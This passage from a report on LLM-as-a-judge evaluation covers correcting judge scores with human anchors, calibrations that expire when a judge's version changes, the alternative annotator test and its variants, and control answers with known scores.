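For graded scores, the simplest correction is to have people score some responses, called anchors, and subtract the judge's average error on them from its other scores. Sunkavalli tested this on the Portuguese exam essays, scored out of 1,000. With ten anchors, the typical error on new essays (the root mean square, which gives large errors more weight) fell from 191 points to 167, averaged over the 12 judges. Adding more anchors helped little, with the error falling to 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

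Stretching or compressing the judge's scores as well as shifting them reduced the error to 154 points, but the improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance. Matching the judge's whole score distribution to the human one gave a larger error, 178 points, because it fitted random patterns in the anchors.

An error of 160 points is still large, since giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180. With a correlation of about 0.5 between judge and human scores, even the best straight-line correction leaves an error of about 156 points. Part of this error is noise in the human scores. The rest is disagreement about individual essays, which shifting or rescaling the judge's scores can't remove.

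Correction had a mixed effect on pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, correction with 100 anchors cut the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share that it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The total share of wrong decisions fell by more than half, to 26%.

Correcting a judge's average score can increase its overrating of poor responses. Adding 88 points to every essay score would cancel the judges' average severity, but it would also raise the apparent overrating of the weakest fifth from 62 points to 150. Regression to the mean may explain some of that overrating, but a single shift still isn't enough if a judge really compresses the scale.

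A team can instead replace each judge score with the average human rating of the responses that received that score. In the ten-response example at the start of this report, the five responses that the judge scored 3 had human ratings of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so each would get 1.6. This corrects the average, but the response that people rated 3 gets the same 1.6 as those they rated 1. The replacement values also depend on how many good and bad responses the calibration set contains.

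### Calibration expires

A correction belongs to one version of a judge. In Sunkavalli's study, every version change altered the average score for the same Portuguese essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |

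A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 for scoring essays between one year and the next would see scores drop by 133 points even if its students wrote equally well. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false drop on average, and the remaining error was at most about 13 points in 95% of cases.

The school can detect such a change by having both versions score the same essays and comparing the averages. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change needed about 100. This check needs no new human scores, but a team that no longer has access to the old version needs saved scores from it.

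Providers can also change a model without changing its name. To check for such changes, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at several points in the study, with randomness turned off. Sunkavalli found through these checks that Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable partway through, though an unavailable model is much easier to notice than one whose scores have shifted.

A new task or scoring format can also make a calibration useless. When the judges gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, some became much harsher and others more lenient, with changes ranging from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Averaging several scores from the same judge makes the result more stable but doesn't remove the judge's bias.

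### Can the judge replace a human rater?

The alternative annotator test asks whether a judge represents a group of raters as well as one of its own members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for at least three raters and 50 to 100 responses. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater and compare that person's ratings with those of the remaining raters.
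2. Compare the judge's ratings with the same remaining raters.
3. Count how often the judge is at least as close to them as the left-out rater, and how often the left-out rater is at least as close as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge does better than the left-out rater, after giving the judge a small allowance because it is cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for making several comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

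Suppose the judge is at least as close on 80% of the responses and the left-out rater on 85%. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge wins if its rate is reliably above 75%, so it can win even if it is slightly worse than the rater.

The original test works best when the same people rate all the responses, which is often impractical. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) avoid this by replacing one human rating per response with the judge's rating and measuring how much agreement within the group changes. To pass, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10% by default. They tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, and the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the standard prompt and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each judge. About 100 responses were often enough for the test.

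Choosing the best result from many attempts makes success look more common than it is. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested about 56 combinations of models and prompts on each of 103 grading criteria for student answers. At least one combination passed the alternative annotator test for 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of all combinations passed. With so many combinations per criterion, some of the best combinations probably passed by luck, so a team should test its chosen combination again on new responses.

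A pass also applies only to the kind of response tested. In Nagl and colleagues' study, two judges from different companies passed the test on law exam solutions written by people. A team would need to test them again before using them on solutions written by LLMs.

Neither test measures the TNR directly, and the original version can miss extreme leniency. Suppose 7.5% of the responses are bad, the raters never make a mistake, and the judge calls everything good. The judge is worse than a human rater on only 7.5% of the responses, which is within an allowance of 10 points, so it could pass if the test included enough responses. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test for such unbalanced data. Omar and colleagues' version is less likely to miss such leniency because it uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is low for a judge that always chooses the most common label.

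### Answers with a known score

A team can also check a judge with control answers whose correct score is known in advance, as the German public law benchmark *GPBam* does. Its judges (GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen3.6 35B and DeepSeek V4 Flash) gave the official solution a median of 100 points in all 81 cases. A solution to a different case and an answer that only repeated the facts both received 0.

These judges therefore don't give points just for legal language or a professional structure. But the controls were easy, because a judge with the official solution doesn't need to know any law to see that an answer is about another case. The judges agreed much less about real answers. They gave Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, average scores of 70, 74 and 90.

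Harder controls, such as the good answers with one serious planted error that Doddapaneni and colleagues used, are more informative about overrating. The share of planted errors that a judge catches may differ from its TNR for real responses, because real errors may be easier or harder to spot. But a fixed set of such answers can be rescored at almost no cost after every change to the judge or its prompt.
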